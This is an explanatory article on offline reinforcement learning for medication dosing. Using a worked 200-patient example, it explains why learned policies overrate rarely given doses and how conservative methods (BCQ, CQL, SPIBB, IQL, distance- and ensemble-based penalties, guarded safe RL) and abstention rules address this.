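# Withholding treatment recommendations that logged data do not support: conservative offline learning and abstention in medication dosing

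## What treatment records can and cannot say about a dose

Hospitals record each patient's condition, the drug doses given, and what happened next. A computer system can learn from these records which dose tends to go with the best outcome for a given kind of patient, and recommend that dose for the next one. Researchers have built such systems for insulin, for the fluids and blood-pressure drugs used in sepsis (organ dysfunction that comes with an infection), and for mechanical ventilator settings. In all of them, the learning method scores every dose, but clinicians give only a narrow range of doses to any one kind of patient. The highest scores can therefore go to doses that clinicians rarely or never gave. Conservative learning methods lower the scores of these doses or exclude them. Abstention rules withhold the recommendation and leave the decision to the clinician.

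### From a chart to states, actions and rewards

In intensive care, for example, a nurse measures the blood glucose of a patient on an insulin infusion, and a clinician then leaves the infusion alone, changes its rate or stops it. They measure and decide again some time later. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, extracted 376,310 such decisions from the records of 12,209 intensive-care patients.

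Each decision starts from a *state*, which is the information the system has about the patient at that moment. Here, the state is up to 400 events from the past seven days, such as laboratory results and drug doses. The *action* is to maintain the infusion, stop it, or change it by one of 14 set amounts. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed, and in Frost and Harris's own experiments it drops steeply when the next glucose reading is too low or too high. The patient is then in a new state, and the cycle repeats. This is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, which is a large assumption for a real patient.

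Rewards can also come late. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used records from 19,275 patients to model sepsis treatment as a series of decisions, one every four hours. Each decision combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions. The reward was zero until the final decision, when it was positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

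A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *behaviour policy* is the pattern of decisions by the treating clinicians that produced the logged data, though nobody wrote it down as a rule. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a new policy for a sequence of decisions from logged data alone, without trying any actions.

Most methods do this by way of the *action value*, or Q-value. Written $Q(s,a)$, it is the long-run outcome to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. "Long-run outcome" means the sum of the rewards to come, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, describe the usual way to estimate it. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the *Bellman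 target*,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward $r$ that followed plus the best estimated value in the next state $s'$. It then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards that target. After many passes through the data, the outcomes at the end of treatment have worked their way back into the values of early decisions, and the new policy takes the highest-valued action in each state. The maximum runs over all actions in the next state, whether or not any clinician ever took them there.

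### Two hundred patients and one high dose

In an invented example, 200 similar patients reach the last decision of their treatment. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Action | Patients | Survivors | Average outcome | 95% interval for the true survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 180 | 126 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Low dose | 19 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| High dose | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

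In this state, the behaviour policy gives no drug with probability 90 per cent, the low dose with 9.5 per cent and the high dose with 0.5 per cent. Because no further decision follows, the estimated value of each action is its average outcome, and a learner that picks the action with the best average will choose the high dose on the basis of one record. If the high dose killed 19 out of 20 such patients, a hospital that had tried it once would still have a one in 20 chance of seeing the patient survive, which would give the dose a perfect average.

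*Support* means how well the logged data cover an action in a given kind of state. Giving no drug has plenty of support here, and the high dose has almost none. An *unsupported action* is one with too few comparable records to judge; much of the literature uses the term "out-of-distribution action". The threshold for "too few" is a judgement call. The low dose's nineteen records are much better than one, but its four-point lead over no drug is still well within the noise.

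Deciding which patients are similar also takes judgement. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm and learned a policy from the groups. When they reran the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. So which records count as comparable, and therefore which doses have support, depends partly on how the analyst happened to group the patients.

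A table of averages has an empty cell for a dose that nobody ever gave, but a neural network fits a function to the recorded doses and returns a value for any dose. A smooth curve through the three averages above, for example, keeps rising and passes 100 per cent survival at a still higher dose. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this *extrapolation error*, the error in an action's estimated value where there are few or no records. They give absent data as the leading cause. They add that a finite set of records distorts the estimated odds of what follows an action (the only recorded patient given the high dose survived, so the estimated chance of survival is 100 per cent), and that training fits the most common records best, which may not be the ones that matter for the new policy.

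Such errors can be underestimates as well as overestimates. If the one high-dose patient had died, the dose would have scored 0.00 on equally weak evidence, and the learner would have passed it over. Choosing the highest score turns these scattered errors into overestimation. If ten rare doses are each given once, and each has a true survival rate of one half, the chance that at least one shows a perfect record is 1,023 in 1,024. Real problems have far more than ten candidates. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) describes ventilator settings with 343 combinations and 146,449 four-hour windows of training data. If clinicians had used all the combinations equally, each would have about 430 windows, before any division by type of patient.

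Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem with sepsis. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Very sick patients nearly always get aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so the estimated value of aggressive treatment was low. The data included no very sick patients who went untreated, so there were no bad outcomes to lower the estimate for minimal treatment.

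### How the maximum carries the error back

In the invented example, the previous decision came a few hours earlier, when there were 500 patients. Clinicians treated 300 of them early, and 240 survived, a survival rate of 0.80. They waited with the other 200, who are the patients in the table. Of those, 126 + 14 + 1 = 141 survived, or about 0.71. Treating early looks better on these figures.

The Bellman target for waiting makes no use of the 0.71. With no reward in between and no discounting, it is

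$$0 + \max(0.70,\ 0.74,\ 1.00) = 1.00.$$

Waiting now has an estimated value of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for early treatment, so the learned policy waits in order to give the high dose later. The 200 records of waiting don't prevent this error, because it comes from the estimated value of the next state. Any earlier decision would inherit the same error. Using the maximum makes sense when a better action really is available at the next step, since a planner should count on taking it, but a single lucky record can make an action look better than it is.

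Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error in an action value after $k$ rounds of training, and $\delta_k$ the error that round $k$ adds by missing its own target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

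The error at the current step is at most the fresh error plus the discounted worst error one step ahead. Training never directly reduces the fresh error on unsupported actions, because there are no records of those actions to fit. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues mapped how large errors spread from poorly supported squares to well-supported ones. They also trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The estimated values became enormous while the robot's actual results were negative, and a larger data set of the same kind did not help.

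Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the cause more precisely. They trained two learners with the same algorithm and the same data on a simulated hopping robot, but only one learner controlled the robot and generated the data. The other learned only from the records and did much worse in every trial. The experiments show that the mechanism is real, but because they used robots, they don't show how large its effect is in hospital data.

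### Why a hospital cannot try the dose and see

A learner that acts while it learns tends to correct its overestimates. When it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful in that setting, because they lead the learner to try new actions. In the example, the next patient would get the high dose. If that patient died, that one death would lower the average from 1.00 to 0.50, below both alternatives, and the learner would stop choosing the high dose.

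Levine and colleagues rule out using a partly trained policy on patients, and add that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained one. Offline learning removes this danger but can be unsafe for a different reason. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

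Hospitals test doses on people in clinical trials, with consent and some prior reason to think the dose is worth testing, and a perfect score from one record is a poor reason. Trials are also scarce, which Frost and Harris attribute to ethical and practical barriers. For most doses, existing records are the only data available, and they cluster around what clinicians already do. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, conclude that learning from these records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

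### Unusual doses, unfamiliar patients and confounded records

An action value can be badly wrong for several largely unrelated reasons. One is that the records include many similar patients but few or no cases in which they received the action, as with the high dose in the example. Comparing actions requires what statisticians call *positivity* or *overlap*, which means that each action must have had some chance of happening given the patient's history $H_t$, or $P(A_t = a \mid H_t) > 0$. Strict protocols violate this condition. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) gives the example of a rule that always starts dialysis once creatinine, a marker of kidney function, exceeds 3.0. Under this rule, the records contain no patients above the threshold who went without dialysis and could serve as a comparison.

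Patients whose records cannot answer a treatment question may be common. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) describes people who lose a lot of weight early in treatment, have no side effects and practically never stop at six months. However many of them the data contain, the effect of stopping at six months stays unknown. If no patient of a given type ever begins the treatment plan in question, the data cannot narrow the outcome's possible range, which for survival is 0 to 100 per cent. Dropping such patients can give a more stable estimate, but as *DOLCE* (2025) notes, it typically changes which patients the estimate applies to.

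An unfamiliar patient's state lies outside the data. Eghbali and colleagues classed a ventilated patient as atypical if any starting measurement was in the top or bottom 1 per cent. This covered 5,942 of 29,270 patients, about a fifth, so with dozens of measurements it is fairly ordinary to be unusual in some respect. Levine and colleagues explain why unfamiliar patients cause harm at a different stage from unusual doses. Training uses only recorded states, so unfamiliar patients cannot corrupt it and the harm occurs when the policy is in use. Unusual doses corrupt training itself, through the maximum over doses in the Bellman target.

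Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, explain that a policy can reach an unfamiliar state through an unsupported action, chance or an outside disturbance. The policy has not been trained for that state, so its next action may lead further from the data. Avoiding unusual doses does not fully prevent this. Yan, Shen and colleagues, in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, stress that even a familiar action often leads to a state outside the data.

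*Confounding* is the bias that arises when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. It can occur even when the records include many similar patients given the same dose. Suppose clinicians withheld the drug from patients who looked well at the bedside, but never recorded that impression. The survival rate of 0.70 (126 of 180) would then describe how patients who look well do without the drug, and would be too high for a patient who looks ill. With 18,000 records instead of 180, the estimate would be just as misleading, but its interval would be narrower. Confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is. The 2019 guidelines describe severely ill sepsis patients who get fluids earlier and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful.

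Counting records can reveal a lack of support, as with unusual doses or unfamiliar patients, but it cannot reveal confounding, in which unrecorded factors influence both the dose and the outcome. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), no one can use the records to test an assumption about how strong these hidden influences are. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that when hidden factors affect every decision, the bias from even slight confounding can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

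One remedy is to record more about each patient and compare similar patients, but *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes a trade-off, since each added variable makes support harder to get. Five yes-or-no variables would divide the 200 patients into 32 possible groups. The 19 low-dose patients can appear in at most 19 of these, so at least 13 groups have no low-dose record.

### Penalise, exclude or abstain

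The same 200 records can lead to no drug, a low dose or no recommendation, depending on how a designer who distrusts the high dose's value of 1.00 deals with it. The designer can penalise actions with few records during training. Subtracting, say, 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of records from each action's value gives 0.67 for no drug, 0.65 for the low dose and 0.60 for the high dose, so the system recommends no drug. If the designer instead excludes any action with fewer than ten records from the choice, the system recommends the low dose, with a value of 0.74. The system can also abstain, which means it leaves the values unchanged but shows no recommendation when its preferred dose has fewer than ten records. What happens then is called the *fallback*, which may be the clinician's own decision, a standard protocol or an unchanged dose.

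The options also affect the earlier decision differently. The penalty lowers the target for waiting from 1.00 to 0.67. Exclusion lowers it to 0.74, provided it applies inside the maximum and not just to the final choice. Both values are below the 0.80 for early treatment, so the system correctly recommends treating early. Abstaining at the bedside leaves the target for waiting at 1.00. The system would give no advice about the high dose but would still recommend waiting, because that target depends on a dose it will never recommend. A check on support would not block this recommendation, since waiting has 200 records.

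Abstention works better for unfamiliar patients. A penalty on doses that were rare among recorded patients does little for someone who resembles none of them, while a bedside check can detect the mismatch and withhold the recommendation. All three approaches are weak against confounding, since 180 biased records would still meet any minimum-count requirement. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) notes that conservative algorithms reduce extrapolation but cannot repair causal effects that the data do not identify.

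Kumar and colleagues show that tighter restrictions on actions reduce the spread of error but are more likely to exclude the best policy. Some restrictions are imposed before learning starts. Frost and Harris removed every insulin change above 5.5 units an hour from their labelled decisions as an outlier, to keep models within safer adjustments. A model trained on those decisions cannot learn to recommend a larger change, even if one was right for some patient.

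## How conservative methods penalise or exclude unsupported actions

Conservative methods differ mainly in how they measure support. Some use the share of similar patients who received the action. Others use the number of records, the disagreement between several models, or the distance to the nearest recorded decision. Applied to the 200 patients in the invented example, these measures can lead to different doses, and only some of the measures change as the data set grows.

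### Batch-constrained Q-learning sets a minimum share

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes actions that clinicians rarely took in similar states. Fujimoto and colleagues designed it for robots, whose movements vary continuously. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) then adapted it to a fixed list of actions, such as a set of dose levels.

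The algorithm trains a model $G(a\mid s)$ that predicts how likely a clinician is to take each action in a given state. It compares each action with the most common one and keeps only those for which

$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a\mid s)} > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. In each round of training, the algorithm draws a batch of recorded steps, finds the highest-valued action that passes this test in each next state, and uses that action's value in the Bellman target. The final policy takes the highest-valued action that passes. With $\tau$ at 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\tau$ at 1 it imitates the recorded actions.

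In the example, the low dose has a share of 0.095 and no drug has a share of 0.90, a ratio of 0.106. The ratio for the high dose is 0.0056. A threshold of 0.1 allows the low dose, which has the highest value of the remaining options, 0.74. A threshold of 0.3 excludes both doses, so the system recommends no drug. The low dose barely passes the 0.1 threshold. If one of the 19 low-dose patients had gone without the drug, the ratio would be 18/181, or 0.099, and the system would recommend no drug.

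An infusion rate can take any value, so there is no list of actions to filter. The original version of BCQ instead uses a model to propose several actions resembling the recorded ones. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most a set amount, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest value. The result is close to imitation with one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches unrestricted Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the allowed adjustment increase.

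Excluding actions outright can rule out the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that BCQ cannot discover the best action in a state if the behaviour policy never takes it there, however large the data set is.

The gains over existing behaviour may also be modest. Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline methods on Atari video games, using 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained program that made some of its moves at random. BCQ beat the other offline methods, but it performed about as well as the same program without the random moves, and the researchers liken it to robust imitation. The hospital equivalent would be a system that recommends what clinicians usually do, without their stray decisions. That could still be useful, but it falls far short of finding a better treatment.

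### Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual training objective, so that the algorithm minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

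averaged over the recorded states. Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the records. The squared term is the usual one, which pulls each value towards its Bellman target. The first term pushes down the values of actions drawn from a comparison distribution $\mu$, which the designer chooses. The second pushes up the values of the actions clinicians took. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

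If each action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

If the comparison distribution is uniform, $\mu$ is 1/3 for each of the three actions in the example, and the bracket is −0.63 for no drug, 2.51 for the low dose and 65.67 for the high dose.

| $\alpha$ | No drug | Low dose | High dose | Recommendation |
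|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.737 | 1.000 | High dose |
| 0.01 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.343 | Low dose |
| 0.1 | 0.763 | 0.486 | −5.567 | No drug |

The method selects the high dose if $\alpha$ is below about 0.004, no drug if it is above about 0.012, and the low dose only in the narrow range between. The 200 records are little help in choosing $\alpha$. Both positive settings in the table do correct the earlier decision, because they lower the target for waiting to 0.712 or 0.763, below the 0.80 for early treatment.

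A survival rate cannot be −5.567. CQL's values can rank actions, but presenting them to clinicians as expected outcomes would be misleading. The values can also be too high. For example, the value for no drug ends up above its observed average of 0.70. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average value under the learned policy is a lower bound on the true one, but they do not claim this for each action separately. Without the second term, every action value would be a lower bound. In the table, dropping that term would lower all three values by exactly $\alpha$ and leave their order unchanged.

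If no clinician ever took an action, its share is zero and the formula has no finite answer, because training keeps lowering the action's value. In a neural network the actions share parameters, so lowering the value of one dose also changes the values of others. This limits how far the value falls but makes the size of the penalty hard to predict.

In practice, many implementations of CQL replace the uniform distribution with one that gives more weight to actions that currently have high values. The penalty for each record then becomes

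$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big].$$

The three unpenalised values in the example would give weights between 30 and 40 per cent, so the result would be much the same at first. But if the designer had scored survival as 100 instead of 1, the high dose would start with nearly all the weight. The reward scale therefore affects how the method treats each dose, and an $\alpha$ that works in one study may not work in another.

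CQL has been influential partly because it is simple. Kumar and colleagues added it to standard algorithms with fewer than 20 lines of code, and on many simulated tasks the resulting policies earned two to five times the reward of policies trained with earlier methods.

### SPIBB requires a minimum number of records

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the clinicians' behaviour only where there are enough records. Laroche and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). The algorithm counts the records for each action in each state and marks every action with no more than $N_{\min}$ records as unsupported. Those actions keep the probability they had under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. All the remaining probability goes to the supported action with the highest value:

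$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(a\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is unsupported}\\[2pt] 1-\sum_{\text{unsupported } a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best supported action}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm then recalculates the action values under this new policy, reassigns the probabilities, and repeats until they settle.

With a minimum of 10 in the example, only the high dose is unsupported. It keeps its probability of 0.5 per cent, and the low dose gets the other 99.5 per cent. With a minimum of 20, the low dose is also unsupported and keeps its 9.5 per cent. Giving no drug is then the only supported action, so it gets the remaining 90 per cent, and the new policy matches the clinicians' behaviour exactly.

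SPIBB falls back on what clinicians already do, so the rarely used high dose stays in the policy at its old rate and is never forbidden. This makes sense for proving that the new policy is unlikely to do much worse than the old one. It is less natural for a bedside system, which would have to decide whether to recommend an untested dose to one patient in 200 because clinicians once did.

A second version of SPIBB lets the probability of an unsupported action fall but not rise. The original paper illustrates the difference with one unsupported action, which has a behaviour probability of 0.1 and the lowest value, and two supported actions with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The first version leaves the unsupported action at 0.1 and gives the combined 0.7 to the better supported action. The second version also moves the 0.1 to that action, raising its probability to 0.8. In the 200-patient example,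 both versions give the same result because the high dose has the highest value. If the one patient who received the high dose had died, the second version would have reduced that dose's probability to zero.

Researchers also choose the minimum count. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. *More for Less* (2023) shows that the count needed for SPIBB's formal guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

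Counting also requires states that repeat. Two intensive-care patients almost never have identical measurements, so the analyst has to group patients or estimate counts from similar cases. Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their Atari experiments partly because estimating the counts would have required many more design choices.

### Shares and counts give different answers as data grow

Suppose the hospital collects a hundred times as many records in the same proportions. There are now 18,000 patients given no drug, 1,900 given the low dose and 100 given the high dose. All 100 patients given the high dose survived, so the 95 per cent interval for the survival rate at that dose, which ran from 0.03 to 1.00, now runs from 0.96 to 1.00.

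| Rule | 200 patients | 20,000 patients, same shares |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, threshold 0.1 | Low dose | Low dose |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Low dose | Low dose |
| SPIBB, minimum 10 | Low dose (99.5 per cent) | High dose |
| SPIBB, minimum 20 | Same as clinicians | High dose |

The CQL penalty depends on the share of patients who received the dose, which is still 0.5 per cent, so the high dose keeps its value of 0.343. BCQ still excludes it for the same reason. Under either minimum count the high dose has enough records, and SPIBB recommends it. (Confounding could still explain the perfect record.)

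Relying on shares can also admit actions with too little data. If only three patients of some type exist and each received a different action, every share is one third. The CQL penalty is then zero for all three actions and BCQ admits them all, so either method would favour an action whose only recipient happened to survive. A minimum count of 10 would exclude all three and keep the clinicians' behaviour.

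CQL's theory does take the number of records into account, through $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for a lower bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so a hundredfold increase in records allows an $\alpha$ ten times smaller. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the high dose in the larger data set would have a value of 0.934, the highest of the doses. But someone would have to retune $\alpha$, and a single setting must still apply to both common and rare types of patient.

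*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how the penalty grows as a policy departs from past behaviour. Without approximation error, the gap between CQL's estimate and the expected value follows

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.11 for a policy that never gives the drug, 9.5 for one that always gives the low dose and 199 for one that always gives the high dose. The paper also reports results for CQL trained on simulated-robot data that mixed expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the proportion of random records increased. This is consistent with a penalty based on each action's share of the records, since good actions become rarer as random records are added, though worse data could hurt a learner in other ways.

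### Implicit Q-learning uses only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the maximum over all actions in the Bellman target. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). It has three steps, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes out as three losses:

1. Learn a state value $V(s)$, which summarises the values of the actions that clinicians took in that state.
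2. Move each action value $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Train the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving each one the weight $\exp\big(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$, so that better actions count for more.

The first step uses *expectile regression*, a form of averaging that can lean towards the higher values. It minimises

$$|\kappa-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

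where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the action value is below the state value and 0 otherwise. If $\kappa$ is 0.7, actions better than $V(s)$ get a weight of 0.7 and worse ones get 0.3. At 0.5 the result is the ordinary average. As *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on industrial process control, explains, $V(s)$ approaches the best value that the recorded actions support as $\kappa$ moves towards 1.

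The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from IQL that offline learning can improve on past behaviour without maximising over unsupported actions. But "unsupported" here means absent from the data. The high dose in the example appears once, so IQL uses that record. The state's value is 0.705 when $\kappa$ is 0.5, 0.710 at 0.7, 0.725 at 0.9 and 0.802 at 0.99. The last value is just above the 0.80 for early treatment, so at that setting the system would again recommend waiting because of one lucky survivor.

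The third step has the same weakness. The clinicians gave the high dose 0.5 per cent of the time. The learned policy gives it 1.2 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 3, 9 per cent at 10, and 97 per cent at 30. IQL therefore protects well against doses that nobody gave, but its protection against doses that clinicians gave once or twice depends on cautious settings of $\kappa$ and $\beta$.

### Penalties for disagreement between models

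Another way to detect poor support is to train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. Where records are plentiful, they should all arrive at similar values. Where there are none, each network extrapolates in its own way. A designer can subtract a multiple of the variance from the average value:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k(s,a)-\lambda\,\operatorname{var}_k Q_k(s,a).$$

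According to Fujimoto and colleagues, BEAR-QL, the algorithm from the 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, selects actions this way and also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The original BCQ uses a simpler version with two networks. Its Bellman target is a weighted average of their two values, with more weight on the lower one.

Other methods learn a model of how patients respond to treatment and apply the penalty to the reward instead. The learner receives $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next state. This steers the policy towards treatments whose effects the model can predict and limits the build-up of errors when the model simulates many steps in a row.

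Disagreement between networks, unlike a share, can fall as records accumulate, and measuring it does not require grouping patients. But the networks can all give similar values that are wrong. In the example, every network trained on all 200 records would fit the one high-dose survivor and give the dose a value near 1.00, leaving little disagreement to penalise. Training each network on a different random resample helps somewhat, because about 37 per cent of resamples would leave that patient out. Networks with the same design may still extrapolate in the same direction, and each added network increases the computation needed for training.

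### Penalties for distance from recorded decisions

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, replaces the group of networks with a measure of distance. The method, Geo-IQL, treats each recorded decision as a point whose coordinates are the patient's measurements and the action. It computes the average distance from each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The closest-packed 30 per cent of decisions receive no penalty. For the rest, it converts the distance to a standard score $U$ and lowers the reward:

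$$r_{\text{geo}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda(s,a)\,\max(0,U(s,a)).$$

The weight $\lambda(s,a)$ grows with the distance, up to twice a base value. Ordinary IQL then runs on the altered rewards. Because the data set does not change, the algorithm can calculate every penalty once before training.

This addresses IQL's weakness in the example, because the high-dose record has no other high-dose records nearby and would probably receive a large penalty. Wanjari tested the method on three simulated robots, where a score of 100 is expert performance. On the hopping robot, Geo-IQL scored 98.9, compared with 80.1 for IQL and 82.6 for CQL, and its results varied much less between training runs. On the other two robots, the differences between Geo-IQL and IQL were within the normal variation.

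In a sepsis data set, Geo-IQL agreed with clinicians on 64 per cent of decisions, compared with 69 per cent for IQL. In the last few steps before discharge or death, Geo-IQL agreed with them more often than IQL did (86 per cent against 75). Wanjari interprets this as strategic improvement on clinical practice, mainly because Geo-IQL's actions had slightly higher estimated values than the clinicians' actions, by 0.014, whereas IQL's were lower by 0.017. But those estimates come from the method's own action values, whose accuracy is in doubt. Agreement in the final steps does not prove benefit either, because some of those patients died.

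Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance to the nearest record gives a lower bound on the true value, provided that values change smoothly and are accurate on the recorded data. But the algorithm calculates penalties only for recorded decisions, where that distance is zero, so it never applies this penalty to the unrecorded doses that the proof is about. It relies on IQL to avoid those doses.

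Any measure of distance also depends on units. Wanjari rescales the patient's measurements but not the action, because in robotics the raw size of a movement has a physical meaning. The same change in fluid volume would count as 500 if the records use millilitres and 0.5 if they use litres, so the units a hospital prescribes in could affect which decisions look isolated.

### Eligible actions

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, use distance for exclusion. For a patient in state $x$, an action is eligible only if a clinician gave it to a recorded patient within a set distance $\delta$:

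$$A(x)=\{a:\ \text{some record }(x',a)\text{ has }\operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le\delta\}.$$

After every training step, the algorithm sets the probability of all other actions to zero and rescales the rest.

The method searches directly for the policy with the best estimated outcome, without using a Bellman target. It estimates that outcome from recorded patients whose treatment matches what the policy would do. A policy can therefore raise its estimate by choosing treatments not recorded for patients who did badly, because those patients drop out of the average. The eligibility rule limits this by keeping the policy close to treatments that similar patients received.

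A threshold on predicted shares, as in BCQ, could in theory also exclude unsupported actions. Liu and colleagues argue that it can fail when there are so many possible states that almost every recorded state appears only once. A model must then estimate the shares, and it may assign a reasonable probability to an action that no similar patient received. They also considered using a fixed number of nearest neighbours, but rejected this because even the nearest neighbours of an unusual patient may not be similar to that patient.

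The comparison used a simulator of brain tumour growth, with a monthly decision on whether to give chemotherapy. A score of 0 stands for random treatment and 100 for the best policy found by trial and error in the simulator. When the state left out relevant history, the eligible-action method scored 95.9, a share threshold with the same kind of policy search scored 77.0, and BCQ scored 13.6. With a complete state, BCQ scored 82.7, the eligible-action method 89.5, and another conservative Q-learning method 100.0. Much of the eligible-action method's advantage therefore came from not relying on the Markov assumption, though its lead over the share threshold remained.

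On the records of 14,971 sepsis patients, the eligible-action policy had an estimated value of 92.3, compared with 81.1 for the clinicians. No patient received treatment under the policy. The estimate is based on the equivalent of 437 of the 2,995 patients in the test set, because few patients received the treatment that the policy would have chosen.

One nearby record is enough to make an action eligible. If all 200 patients in the example lie within the set distance of each other, the high dose is eligible for every patient. The rule excludes doses that no similar patient received. A designer who also wants to guard against a single good outcome that happened by chance would have to require several nearby records.

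### Restricting patient states as well as actions

Yan and colleagues argue that restricting actions is not enough, because a sequence of individually familiar actions can still lead to a patient state unlike any in the records, where the estimated values are unreliable. Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (NeurIPS 2025), therefore restricts both the actions and the patient states they lead to.

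It first draws a boundary around the combinations of state and action that are common in the data. In practice, it estimates how densely the records cluster around each combination and sets a cut-off. A function $g(s,a)$ is 0 inside the boundary and 1 outside. The algorithm also learns a model of how patients respond, simulates treatment courses, and searches for the policy with the highest reward for which

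$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}g(s_h,a_h)\right]\le \bar c.$$

The sum counts the steps $h$ that a treatment course spends outside the boundary, giving later steps less weight, and $\bar c$ is the highest average sum the designer will accept. Yan and colleagues call this restriction the guardian. Separate limits on the patient's condition require oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These limits can rule out harmful treatment even when it is common in the records.

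A method that judges each action by the share of clinicians who chose it can allow a sequence of actions that very few patients received. Suppose that in every four-hour window, half of clinicians give a large volume of fluid, whatever came before. A share of one half passes any reasonable threshold, so BCQ would allow a policy that gives the large volume every time. Yet ten large volumes in a row would occur in only one stay in 1,024, or about 18 of the 18,923 intensive-care stays that Yan and colleagues used. Requiring at least 20 recorded cases of an action would block the tenth large volume, provided that the state includes the total fluid given so far.

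Because patients' responses to treatment are random, a recorded action can also lead to a state outside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that using only recorded actions removes extrapolation error if each action always has the same result and the data include every state that follows, but patients do not respond so predictably. The criticism does not apply equally to all earlier methods, however. One of BCQ's stated aims was to lead to familiar states, and it used the lower of two value estimates partly for that purpose.

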